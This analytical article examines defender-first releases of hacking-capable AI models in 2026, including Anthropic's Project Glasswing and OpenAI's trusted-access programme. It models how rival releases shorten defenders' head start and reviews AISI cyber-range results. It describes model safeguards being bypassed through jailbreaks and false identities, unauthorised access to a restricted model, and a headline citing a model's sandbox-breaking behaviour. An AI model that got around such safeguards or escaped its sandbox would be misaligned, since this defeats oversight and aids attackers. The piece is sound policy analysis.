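# How rival closed-model developers limit a defender-first release of AI hacking capability

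## What a defender-first release is and how another developer can end it

In a defender-first release, the developer of an AI model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws gives it first to people who protect software and networks. Everyone else gets it later, or only in a restricted form. This is a kind of staged release, which means giving different groups access to a model at different times. The practice became widely known in April 2026, when two American companies, Anthropic (maker of the Claude models) and OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), restricted new models because of their hacking ability within a week of each other.

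A defender-first release is meant to let defenders repair the worst flaws before attackers have an equally good tool for finding them. But a developer can hold back only its own model. If a competitor offers a substitute, meaning another model good enough for the attacker's purpose, the defenders' head start ends, however well the first developer chose its partners.

Both companies restricted access to closed models. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves, and customers send requests through an app or a programming interface (API). The developer can therefore refuse a request, watch for suspicious patterns and shut an account. A developer that publishes open weights loses these controls, because anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines, and nobody can monitor or recall the copies.

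### Why one model serves both attack and defence

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its makers never intended. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw, and a patch is the repair. Attackers and defenders find vulnerabilities the same way, by reading the code, guessing where it might fail and testing the guess. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a maintainer about to fix them or from someone planning a break-in. Writing exploits also has honest uses. Security staff write them to prove that a flaw is serious, and companies pay for penetration tests, which are mock attacks on their own systems.

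A developer can build a model that is good at hacking without intending to. According to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview, the model it restricted in April, for these skills. They came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and the improvements that made the model better at patching vulnerabilities also made it better at exploiting them. If that is right, a head start is hard to rely on, because every competitor trying to build a better programming assistant is also moving toward a substitute for the restricted model, whether it means to or not.

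Finding flaws and exploiting them are still separate skills. Claude Opus 4.6 found serious flaws in many projects but almost never turned one into a working exploit by itself. Mythos Preview did so often enough that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training could ask for an exploit in the evening and have a complete one the next morning. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names this ability as a primary motive for restricting the model. The public could already use Opus 4.6 to find some bugs, so in April Anthropic was mainly withholding the ability to turn bugs into attacks without an expert.

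### Why defenders need time

An attacker needs one working exploit, while defenders have to find the flaw, confirm it, report it to the program's maintainers, write a patch, test it and ship it, and then every user has to install it. Anthropic had professional human reviewers check the most severe findings before sending them to maintainers, to avoid burying the maintainers in reports. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that, by launch day, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found.

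Hurrying is also dangerous because a patch can break the system it is supposed to protect. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) gives the example of a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted airports in 2024. Developers therefore test patches for conflicts before releasing them, and administrators at hospitals or power companies test again before installing them.

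The last stretch, between publishing a patch and installing it, is also the most exposed. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program, see what changed and work back to the flaw, which remains open on every machine without the update. This used to be slow, specialised work. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft had published the relevant patch. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, timed Mythos Preview on the same task with 18 Firefox patches. The model produced its first working exploit in just under an hour, while the median time from a fix to the Firefox release containing it was 19 days. For Windows, they used Microsoft's Autopatch service as an example of fairly quick patching. It typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of the machines in a fleet, and forces a restart only on day 11.

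Anthropic measured its own model, and the Firefox test used only the browser's JavaScript engine. A real attacker would also have to choose targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Even allowing generously for all that, the gap between hours and weeks is large, which explains why a few months of exclusive use could be worth having. Defenders can use the time to find flaws and to get faster at installing fixes.

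### The two designs of April 2026

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, among them Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could run the model Mythos Preview on their own code and on open-source code. Anthropic promised to cover up to $100 million of the cost of using the model and to give another $4 million to groups that work on open-source security. It had no plan to release the model to all paying customers.

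Anthropic said it restricted access because it expected competition and the spread of such capabilities: "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. The economist Thomas Mosk, who has studied which parties got access, notes in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) that Anthropic's existing terms excluded Chinese and Russian firms altogether. Independent researchers who hunt for bugs in other companies' software and live partly on the rewards did not get access either.

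OpenAI responded on 14 April by expanding Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme it had started in February. Trusted access means giving verified defenders a model with fewer cyber safeguards, which are the refusals, classifiers (automatic filters that flag dangerous requests), monitoring and account checks that keep a hosted model from helping with attacks. OpenAI said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was extending the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant of GPT-5.4 that has additional training for security work and refuses fewer legitimate security requests. Only the highest tiers of the programme could get this variant, and OpenAI began with a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

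OpenAI's reason reads like a reply to Anthropic, though OpenAI named no one. It did not think it practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and preferred identity checks and other objective criteria to a list of invited users.

The news agency AFP, in a report carried by The Standard, presented the two announcements as similar restrictions. They were similar in spirit, but the companies withheld different things. Anthropic gave outsiders no access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI let them use GPT-5.4 with its safeguards on, and reserved a more permissive version with some added skills for vetted users. A head start like Anthropic's lasts until someone else offers a comparable model. One like OpenAI's also depends on the public model's safeguards holding up from the first day.

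The designs have since become more similar. In October 2026 Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into its own trusted access scheme. *Cyber Verification Program* describes the scheme's three tiers. Individuals can join the lowest tier with a government identity document and a description of their work. The highest is for teams that test systems such as power grids, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant.

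### The defender-first window

The defender-first window is the period when selected defenders have a cyber capability that attackers cannot yet get from any source. It opens when the defenders start work, which may be before any announcement. Many Glasswing partners, for example, had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks by 7 April.

Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* named an older, related idea, the "adaptation buffer". This is the gap between the most advanced models and those that have spread widely, a limited period in which society knows what bad actors will soon be able to do and can prepare. The buffer exists even if the developer lets nobody use its model. The defender-first window is narrower because it requires defenders to have the tool.

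The condition "from any source" is hard to meet, and it makes the length of the window depend on the attacker. A criminal group must wait for something it can buy or download, while an intelligence service may be able to steal a model or have one built. The length also depends on the task. Public models were probably good enough before Glasswing began for an attacker who only needed help spotting simple bugs, so little of that window remained.

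The window can end in four ways:

- The developer releases the model more widely itself. Anthropic said from the start that it hoped eventually to offer models of this class at scale, once it had better safeguards.
- A rival releases a comparable closed model.
- Somebody publishes open weights of comparable ability. Ee and Kraprayoon put the past lag of open-weight models behind the frontier at about eight months.
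- The model leaks, or someone steals it or copies its abilities. The copying can work through distillation, which means training another model on the first one's answers.

Mythos Preview was at risk of leaking from the start. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that an unauthorised group had reached the model partly through a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor and partly by guessing its online location. The group got in on the day of the Glasswing announcement, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. It reportedly did not use the model for attacks, and Anthropic said it had found no evidence of an effect on its core systems. A developer that discovers such intruders can limit the damage by cutting off their access, but it could not do this if someone had stolen the model's weights.

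A developer can choose its own release date and spend money on guarding its weights and vetting its contractors, but it can't control when a competitor releases a model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argued that controlling how AI capabilities spread becomes less feasible as the number of advanced developers grows. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. Open-weight models have usually trailed the best closed ones, so another closed model is most likely to end the defenders' head start. The remaining question is how soon one will arrive and in what form.

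### Having a capability, offering it, and offering it without protection

"A rival has caught up" can mean three things, with quite different consequences for defenders.

A rival's catching up can mean that its model has the capability. Evidence for this comes mostly from tests, including those of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines models from several developers. One important kind of test uses a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model has to carry out a whole intrusion. Mosk describes a range with 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and no active defenders. Two models are at parity on a test when the difference between their results is within the test's margin of error. But testers who want to know what a model can do may switch off its safeguards, as Xiao and colleagues did with Anthropic's public models. Parity in such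 a test shows what the rival's model could do, but is little evidence of what a criminal can get from it.

While the rival keeps its model in-house, defenders keep their head start over most attackers, but a second company can now leak the capability and decide when to sell it. The exception is a government that conducts hacking operations and can use the rival's model, since it does not have to wait for a release.

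It can also mean that the rival offers the capability with safeguards. Anthropic's later products show that a developer can release a model widely while restricting its hacking capability. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, both from November 2026, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, but organisations must apply for Mythos. When a Fable user asks for an exploit or a penetration test, a classifier blocks the request and an older model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A similar release by a rival shortens defenders' head start without ending it. Attackers can try to get around the restrictions with false identities or jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards).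 But the release also gives some capability to defenders whom the first developer left out, so it may even help defence on balance.

A rival can also offer the capability without effective safeguards, either as open weights or as a hosted model with filters that are easy to bypass. Only this kind of release completely ends the defenders' head start, because attackers can then use the same capability that the selected defenders have been using.

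Whether a rival's release ends defenders' head start depends largely on how effective its safeguards are, and OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about whether existing safeguards were good enough. In April, OpenAI judged its existing class of safeguards sufficient for broad deployment of its current models, and expected versions of them to be sufficient for more powerful models. In June, Anthropic wrote that releasing Mythos-level capabilities to everyone would require highly robust safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. If a rival had put a model of that class on general sale that summer with the filters then in use, OpenAI's reasoning implies that defenders' head start would have been reduced, while Anthropic's implies that it would have nearly ended. Both companies had a commercial interest in their answer. The dispute depends on how well the filters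 withstand determined attempts to bypass them, which a cyber range test run with the safeguards off cannot measure.

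## How the number and speed of rivals set the length of the window

If a rival's release would give attackers what they need because its safeguards are weak or missing, how long does the defenders' head start last, and how likely is it to be long enough? Two papers each answer part of this question with a mathematical model. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) calculates how long a laboratory should reserve a new model for defenders when nobody else can supply one. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) assumes that attackers can find a substitute elsewhere, and calculates the chance that defenders finish before they do.

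### A race between patching and exploiting

Landolt and colleagues describe the release as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the others respond. The laboratory moves first, and its only decision is how many rounds defenders have the new model while attackers do not. Zero rounds means a public release, and the laboratory can also keep the model from both sides for the whole game. A defender and an attacker then compete over a few software flaws, each taking one action per round.

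The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Shipping always succeeds, but users then take nine rounds to install the patch everywhere. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack in every remaining round. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also start from that. Each attack does damage in proportion to the share of machines still unpatched. The laboratory wants to minimize damage, but it also incurs a fixed penalty for each round it withholds the model.

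Each round lasts seven days, and installation takes nine rounds, based on an industry average of about 63 days to fix a known flaw. Benchmarks mostly record whether a model completed a whole task, so Landolt and colleagues asked a panel of language models to estimate the chance that a given step succeeds in a given week. The panel consisted of five copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, each playing a different security expert, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer, and all given the same benchmark results. Copies of one model can easily make the same mistake, so their modest disagreement probably understates the real uncertainty.

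These are the panel's average estimates for the model that attackers would have had without Mythos Preview, and for Mythos Preview itself:

| Step | Who takes it | Weekly chance of success, Claude Opus 4.6 | Weekly chance of success, Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | both | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Write an exploit | attacker | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Turn a shipped patch into an exploit | attacker | 0.17 | 0.29 |
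| Write a patch | defender | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Test the patch | defender | 0.29 | 0.37 |

The weekly chances in the table can be converted into average times for a single flaw. A step with a weekly chance of 0.25, for example, takes four weeks on average. If both sides use Opus 4.6, the attacker has an exploit after about 12 weeks and the defender ships a patch after about 13. If both use Mythos Preview, the attacker needs 7 weeks and the defender 10, so the attacker's lead grows. If only the defender has Mythos Preview, the patch ships after 10 weeks and the exploit follows after 12, but many machines will still lack the patch when the exploit arrives.

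In Landolt and colleagues' model, the outcome depends on the gap between the two sides' capabilities and hardly at all on the level they share. The model measures the defender's welfare in units of the damage from one attack on a completely unpatched fleet. When both sides were given successively better models, from GPT-4o up to Mythos Preview, attacks became more frequent (rising from 0.27 to 0.34 on the paper's scale) and the defender's welfare barely moved, from −13.79 to −13.22. Keeping the attacker one generation behind raised welfare to −9.47. Mosk argues similarly, in economic terms, that finding a flaw is valuable only if attackers would otherwise have found and used it, so the gain from AI depends on whether it changes who finds flaws first.

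### The answer for Mythos Preview, and who is missing from it

In the model, a laboratory moving from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview does best by giving defenders exclusive access to the new system for 24 rounds, or about 168 days. Compared with an immediate public release, this raises the defender's welfare by 3.48 units and lowers the attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27.

The 168-day figure is less reliable than the finding that some head start is better than none. It applies to a game with two flaws. With one flaw, the best window is 12 rounds, half as long, and Landolt and colleagues never tested more than three flaws because the computation grows too fast. They also had no public data on how much a week of delay costs a laboratory, so they chose a value from the range in which the best window is neither zero nor the whole game. When they redrew the panel's estimates at random, 150 times for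 each of four successive model upgrades, giving defenders early access was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws, with the highest share for Mythos Preview.

The game has no rival laboratory. Attackers stay on the previous generation of model for as long as the leading laboratory decides, since nobody else can sell, publish or lose a better one. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between laboratories to future work. Their 24-round delay is therefore the best plan for a monopolist. If a competitor began selling an equally good model in week 8, the gap between attackers' and defenders' models would close that week. The laboratory would still bear the burden of the other 16 weeks of delay, which would give very little protection.

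### The chance of finishing in time

In Commey's model, a head start works only if defenders finish deploying their protection before a substitute arrives, and before the developer's planned window runs out. The chance of this depends on three quantities, for which simple letters will do:

- *m* is the deployment rate. At a rate of 2.5 a year, defenders take 1/2.5 of a year on average, or just under five months.
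- *s* is the arrival rate of substitutes that attackers can use. At a rate of 4 a year, the average wait is three months.
- *t* is the planned length of the window in years.

Both rates are constant. As long as an event has not happened, it is equally likely to happen on any given day. The chance that defenders are still working after *u* years is then e^(−*mu*), where e is the number 2.718…, and the chance that no substitute has arrived by then is e^(−*su*). Defenders finish at around time *u* with a probability of *m* × e^(−*mu*) per unit of time. This counts as a success only if no substitute has arrived, so Commey multiplies by e^(−*su*). Adding up the results for every moment from the start of the window to its end gives

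chance of success = *m*/(*m* + *s*) × (1 − e^(−(*m* + *s*)*t*))

The fraction *m*/(*m* + *s*) is the defenders' chance of winning if the race had no time limit. The expression in brackets is the chance that either side has won by time *t*. Commey derived the formula for one typical deployment. It also gives the expected share of organisations that finish in time if many deploy at the same average pace. The formula leaves out failed patches and leaks of the model by selected partners, both of which would lower its result.

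Commey's own example shows that even a long head start may protect few organisations. Suppose deployment takes two years on average (*m* = 0.5), substitutes take three months (*s* = 4), and the developer gives defenders a full year before wider release. Each defender's chance of finishing in time is about 11%. Even if the developer never released the model to anyone else, that chance would not rise above 1/9, which is also about 11%.

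Commey proves that if a head start is all the developer gains from a window, and every week of waiting does some harm, the best length shrinks toward zero as *s* grows. A developer facing very fast rivals should then have almost no window. He does not treat this as a case for publishing the weights, because release also helps the many attackers who would never have found a substitute by themselves, and nobody can recall published weights. He compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping a model under the developer's control indefinitely was the best policy in 25.3% of cases in the quarter of the range where capable attackers found substitutes most slowly, and in 12.9% in the quarter where they found them fastest. Fast substitutes weaken the case for restriction, but in this exercise the assumed benefits of open access and the assumed damage from misuse affected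 the ranking at least as much.

### From one rival to four

When attackers have several independent ways to get a substitute, the rates add up. If two rivals each take a year on average, with the same chance of success every day, the average wait for the first is six months. Similarly, in Loury's (1979) model of patent races, the expected time to the first success is one divided by the product of the number of firms and each firm's success rate. The first success comes earlier as more firms compete, even though each spends less on research.

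The following example is only an illustration, since Commey lists both the time attackers need to get a substitute and the time defenders need to deploy protection among the quantities nobody has measured. The example uses his baseline assumption for deployment, *m* = 2.5 a year, and a window of half a year, close to the 24 weeks of Landolt and colleagues. It also assumes that each rival takes a year on average to offer a usable substitute, and that attackers have no other source.

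| Rivals free to release | *s* per year | Average wait for the earliest | Chance that none has arrived after six months | Chance that defenders finish in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no arrival | 100% | 71% |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 61% | 59% |
| 2 | 2 | 6 months | 37% | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 4 months | 22% | 43% |
| 4 | 4 | 3 months | 14% | 37% |

With no rivals, defenders succeed 71% of the time, and they sometimes fail because six months is too short for some deployments. Their chance of success falls to 59% with one rival and to 37% with four. Each of the four is no faster than the single rival, but the defenders' head start ends when the first rival catches up, which tends to happen sooner when there are more of them.

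If three of the four companies agree to hold back, the arrival rate falls from 4 to 1 and the defenders' chance rises from 37% to 59%. That recovers 22 of the 34 percentage points they had lost to competition. Each company's restraint helps defenders more when others are already holding back. The first company to hold back adds about 6 points, the second 7, the third 9 and the fourth 12.

The leading developer gains little by extending its own window. With four rivals, extending it from six months to forever raises the chance that defenders deploy in time only from 37% to 38%, because a rival will nearly always have released a substitute within six months. Faster deployment helps far more. If defenders could double their speed, to an average of about ten weeks, their chance against all four rivals would be 55%, which is almost as good as persuading three of them to wait. The figures in the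 table should not be used as evidence of how quickly defenders actually work.

### Why the fastest company outside an agreement matters most

The example assumed that the four rivals were equally fast. Suppose instead that they are known to be ready after 2, 5, 9 and 14 months. The window then closes after two months, even if the three slower rivals promise to wait. If only the fastest rival waits, the window lasts five months. A promise from a slower rival doesn't lengthen the window unless every faster rival has also promised to wait.

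When the dates are uncertain, the slower companies matter a little, because any of them might finish early. Suppose one rival needs just under five months on average (a rate of 2.5 a year) and three others need two years each (0.5). Together they again make *s* = 4, and the defenders' chance is 37% as before. That chance rises more if the fast company alone agrees to hold back (to 54%) than if all three slow ones do (to 46%).

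The formula also limits what any agreement can achieve. If the fastest company outside the agreement has a rate of *f*, defenders cannot do better than *m*/(*m* + *f*), however long the members hold back. With *m* = 2.5 and an outsider that needs three months on average, the limit is 38%.

Besides other companies' products, Commey's *s* includes theft, leaks, distillation, access bought through intermediaries and foreign releases. These other routes don't depend on a competitor's promise, so their rates stay in the sum even when every rival has agreed to wait. The 71% in the top row of the table therefore cannot be reached in practice.

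### Partial substitutes

In the formula, an attacker either has an adequate substitute or has none. Commey notes that partial substitutes would need a more complicated model, and that one AI system can replace another for finding flaws without replacing it for an autonomous intrusion. The latest cyber-range tests by the UK's AISI show such differences. AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed both simulated networks, the first in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first in 3 of 10 attempts, and AISI did not report it completing the second.

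GPT-5.5 was arguably a substitute for an attacker facing a small network like the first one. An attacker who needed the capability required for the second network was still waiting for a substitute. Both *s* and the window therefore vary by task. Counting every near-equal model as a substitute makes the window look too short for the hardest attacks, while requiring full equality makes it look too long for simple ones.

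A hosted model with safeguards may be a substitute only for the few attackers who can get around them. The game of Landolt and colleagues handles such partial substitutes better than Commey's formula because it treats capability as a matter of degree. A rival that brings attackers halfway from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview leaves the defender with part of the benefit.

The newer Mythos Preview in AISI's result was a later version of the same model, and AISI warned that such versions can noticeably change its estimates without any new release. The gap can therefore widen again during a window if selected defenders get the improved version while rivals' models don't improve.

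### Rivals that have already started

A constant arrival rate means that after five months of work a rival is no closer to success than it was on the first day. Economists know this assumption from models of patent races, where it simplifies the mathematics, but they have long criticized it. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* says that such a contest is not really a race, because no firm can pull ahead.

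Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, replaced the constant rate with one that grows as a firm learns. In his model, one part of a firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment depends on its current effort, and the other depends on the knowledge it has built up, which can fade as staff leave. Without the second part, the model reduces to the constant-rate case.

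AI development looks much more like the version with learning, because companies train models in generations and a half-finished training run is worth something. In a variation on the worked example, suppose a rival has to complete two steps in a row, each taking half a year on average. The rival still takes a year on average, but it is now unlikely to arrive in the first few weeks. With one such rival, defenders have a 66% chance of finishing within a six-month window, compared with 59% at a constant rate. With four, they have a 54% chance instead of 37%. The simple formula is therefore too pessimistic if rivals begin from nothing on the day the window opens.

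But rivals start before that day. If each has already completed one of the two steps, defenders get 50% with one rival and 24% with four, well below the 37% in the table. The length of the window therefore depends on how far along rivals are when it opens, which their long-run average speed does not show. Outsiders rarely know this, and the leading developer may not either.

A lag can also be regular enough to make a rival's arrival predictable. Commey cites an AISI estimate from July 2026 that the leading open-weight systems performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. If that pattern held, a three-month window would be fairly safe from open weights, and an eight-month window would still be running after they had caught up. A model that assumed a constant rate of arrival with the same average lag would overstate the risk of a rival arriving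 within three months and understate it for eight. Commey also warns that the lag between release dates differs from the time a particular attacker needs to get hold of a model and use it.

Rivals may also speed up in response to the leader. Older models of multi-stage races predicted that a firm that falls behind would invest less and drop further back, but in Doraszelski's model the follower eventually works harder than the leader, because the leader's accumulated knowledge lets it ease off. He mentions Intel, which promised a more power-efficient Pentium III after a small competitor, Transmeta, presented a low-power chip. His race ends with the first discovery, which is where a defender-first window begins, so the result carries over loosely at best. Still, it suggests that *s* might rise during the window partly because the leader announced what it had.

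### When rivals advance for the same reasons

Adding the rates together assumes that rivals succeed independently. This is doubtful if hacking ability is a by-product of general progress, as Anthropic said of Mythos Preview. AISI sees the same trend across newer models, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, several developers are likely to reach the goal at about the same time. Commey acknowledges that his formula excludes such common shocks.

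Shared causes make the number of rivals matter less. Suppose again that there are four rivals, each with an average wait of a year, but that half of each one's rate comes from a common advance that would get all four to the goal at once. The rate for the earliest arrival is then 0.5 for the common advance plus 4 × 0.5 for the companies' separate efforts, or 2.5 instead of 4. The defenders' chance is 46%, compared with 37% if the rivals were independent. If the causes were entirely shared, four rivals would be no worse than one, and the chance would be 59%.

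Shared progress also makes restraint by some rivals less effective. With half the progress shared, persuading three of the four to hold back raises the defenders' chance by 13 points, to 59%, rather than by 22 points. With all of it shared, persuading three achieves nothing, because the fourth company arrives on the same day the others would have.

Whatever allowed the leading developer to build its model is probably also available to its rivals, so the leader's success is evidence that they are close. Their average wait, counted from the day the window opens, should be shorter than their past record suggests. If it is four months rather than the year their record suggests, a single rival is enough to lower the defenders' chance to 43%.

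Shared progress has two opposing effects on the window. It makes rivals more likely to arrive at the same time, which at best reduces the threat from the whole group to that of its fastest member alone. It also shortens the wait before they arrive, and this effect has no similar limit. When the leader is only slightly ahead, shared progress therefore probably shortens the window on balance and makes it harder to lengthen again with a partial agreement.

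The first real case fits this. On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview, and that GPT-5.5 was already generally available. If independent rivals each took a year on average, the chance of any arrival within 23 days would be about 22% with four rivals and 6% with one. One early arrival cannot establish a rate, and GPT-5.5 came with safeguards, but the timing is roughly what one would expect if OpenAI had been most of the way to a comparable model when the window opened.

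## How close rival closed models are in hacking tests

GPT-5.5 could shorten the defenders' head start only if it could do what Mythos Preview did. Much of the public evidence on whether it could comes from AISI, which runs the same tests on both companies' models, usually with at least some safeguards switched off.

### Single tasks and whole intrusions

AISI tests hacking ability in two ways. Its narrow tasks each test one skill, such as working out what a compiled program does or breaking a flawed piece of cryptography. Many are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to find a weakness in a target system and exploit it to retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes four tiers of difficulty:

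| Tier | Person who could typically solve the task | Tasks in the 70-task subset for comparisons over time |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | technical background, little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | more than 10 years | 8 |

The full suite has about 95 tasks. According to The Decoder, every leading model had solved all the basic tasks by February 2026, so only the upper tiers still separate the best models.

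In a real intrusion, an attacker must use dozens of such skills in the right order without being told where the next weakness is. AISI's cyber ranges test whether a model can do this. The best known is The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with network access but no passwords, and must complete 32 steps to reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, has seven steps and simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

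For each range, AISI reports how many attempts reached the end and the average number of steps the model completed. The average also counts steps completed in failed attempts, but it is a rough measure. TechInformed notes that the steps don't all involve the same amount of work, and that later ones require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge.

Results also depend on how long AISI lets a model work. It allows up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, for one attempt at a range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was still improving when it reached that limit, so an attacker who can pay for more tokens might get better results than AISI did from either company's model.

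### Level on expert tasks in April

When AISI published its results for GPT-5.5 on 30 April 2026, they included this comparison on the expert tasks:

| Model | Developer | Average success rate on expert tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 71.4% |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 48.6% |

The Decoder reported that the difference between the top two models, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, was within the margin of error. AISI gave each model five attempts per task on average, and all four percentages match whole numbers of successes out of 105, which would be 21 tasks with five attempts each. If AISI calculated them this way, GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times and Mythos Preview 72 times.

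If each model's 105 attempts were independent, chance alone could move the difference between two scores by about 12 percentage points in either direction. GPT-5.5's lead of 2.8 points is therefore too small to show that it was better. The 20-point gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 and the 19-point gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 are larger than chance would normally produce. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because the five attempts at each task tend to succeed or fail together, and 21 tasks are a small sample of what an expert hacker does.

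Mythos Preview's score changed between reports by more than the gap between it and GPT-5.5. AISI's first report on the model gave it 73% on expert tasks, which would have put it ahead of GPT-5.5. A few weeks later, the figure in the comparison was 68.6%, which put it a couple of points behind.

AISI also sorts the narrow tasks by how long a human expert would take, and by this measure the test had almost run out. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, gives results for the six longest tasks, which would take an expert at least eight hours each. Under a tight limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 did the same with five of them, and also solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. Two models that both solve nearly everything look equal even if one of them could go much further on harder tasks. (Both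 still failed about 30% of attempts at expert tasks because length and difficulty are different things. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly.)

### What ten attempts can tell

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step hacking test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 was the second, succeeding in 2 of 10. Both completed about 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in AISI's first report.

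One way to judge a result such as 3 successes against 2, with ten attempts per model, is to work out how often two equally good models would differ by at least that much through luck. Two such models with five successes between them would always differ by at least this much, because five successes cannot be split more evenly than 3 and 2.

AISI's May figures were 6 successes out of 10 for the newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview and 3 out of 10 for GPT-5.5, one more than The Decoder had reported from the April test. The gap between the models could be due to chance, since randomly dividing nine successes between two groups of 10 gives a split at least this uneven about 37% of the time.

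The confidence intervals are just as wide. At the usual 95% level, 3 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and 6 in 10 with a rate from about 26% to 88%. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need around 42 attempts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need nearly 300 per model to tell 20% from 30%. A full attempt at the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, so a government body could afford 42 attempts per model even if the models were considerably more expensive.

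The newer checkpoint's 3 successes on Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, are also weak evidence. GPT-5.5 had failed on that range in April. If it failed ten times out of ten, two equally capable models would still differ this much by chance about 21% of the time. Together, the two ranges and the higher average number of steps make it likely that the newer Mythos Preview was somewhat better than GPT-5.5 at long intrusions, but there is too little data to establish by how much.

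An attacker may not care much about such a difference. Someone who can try five times has an 83% chance of at least one success with a model that succeeds 30% of the time, and a 99% chance with one that succeeds 60% of the time. The weaker model can therefore nearly replace the stronger one against a network where nobody notices failed attempts. Both simulated networks were like this, and the tests did not penalize the models for setting off alarms. On a watched network, the first failed attempt might alert the security staff, so the stronger model would be much more useful.

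### Versions differ more than companies do

The spring results contain a pattern that matters more for the defenders' window than who was ahead. One company's models differed from each other far more than the two companies' best models did:

| Comparison | Test | Results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview | expert tasks | 71.4% and 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 | expert tasks | 52.4% and 48.6% |
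| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 | expert tasks | 71.4% and 52.4% |
| Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 | expert tasks | 68.6% and 48.6% |
| Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 | average steps in The Last Ones | 22 and 16 |
| Mythos Preview, newer and older checkpoint | completed runs of The Last Ones | 6 of 10 and 3 of 10 |

The companies' next-best models also scored nearly the same, so the tie at the top was probably not a coincidence. When a new version adds about 20 points and the rivals are within 4 points of each other, the lead depends mainly on which company released a model most recently.

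A rival can be behind and still look equal in every published test, because a few weeks of progress can make too small a difference for the tests to detect. In February, AISI estimated that the length of the tasks that models can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, tasks would become about 12% longer in the 23 days between Anthropic's announcement and AISI's results for GPT-5.5, and no test with ten attempts could detect that. The calculation is rough, because both companies had their models before those dates and both models were above the earlier trend.

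For the same reason, test scores are a poor guide to how long a window will last. A rival that trails by 20 points may close the gap with a model it has already trained but not yet released. A leading developer could better estimate its remaining time from the rival's training schedule than from the rival's latest score, but that schedule is confidential.

### More finishers by July

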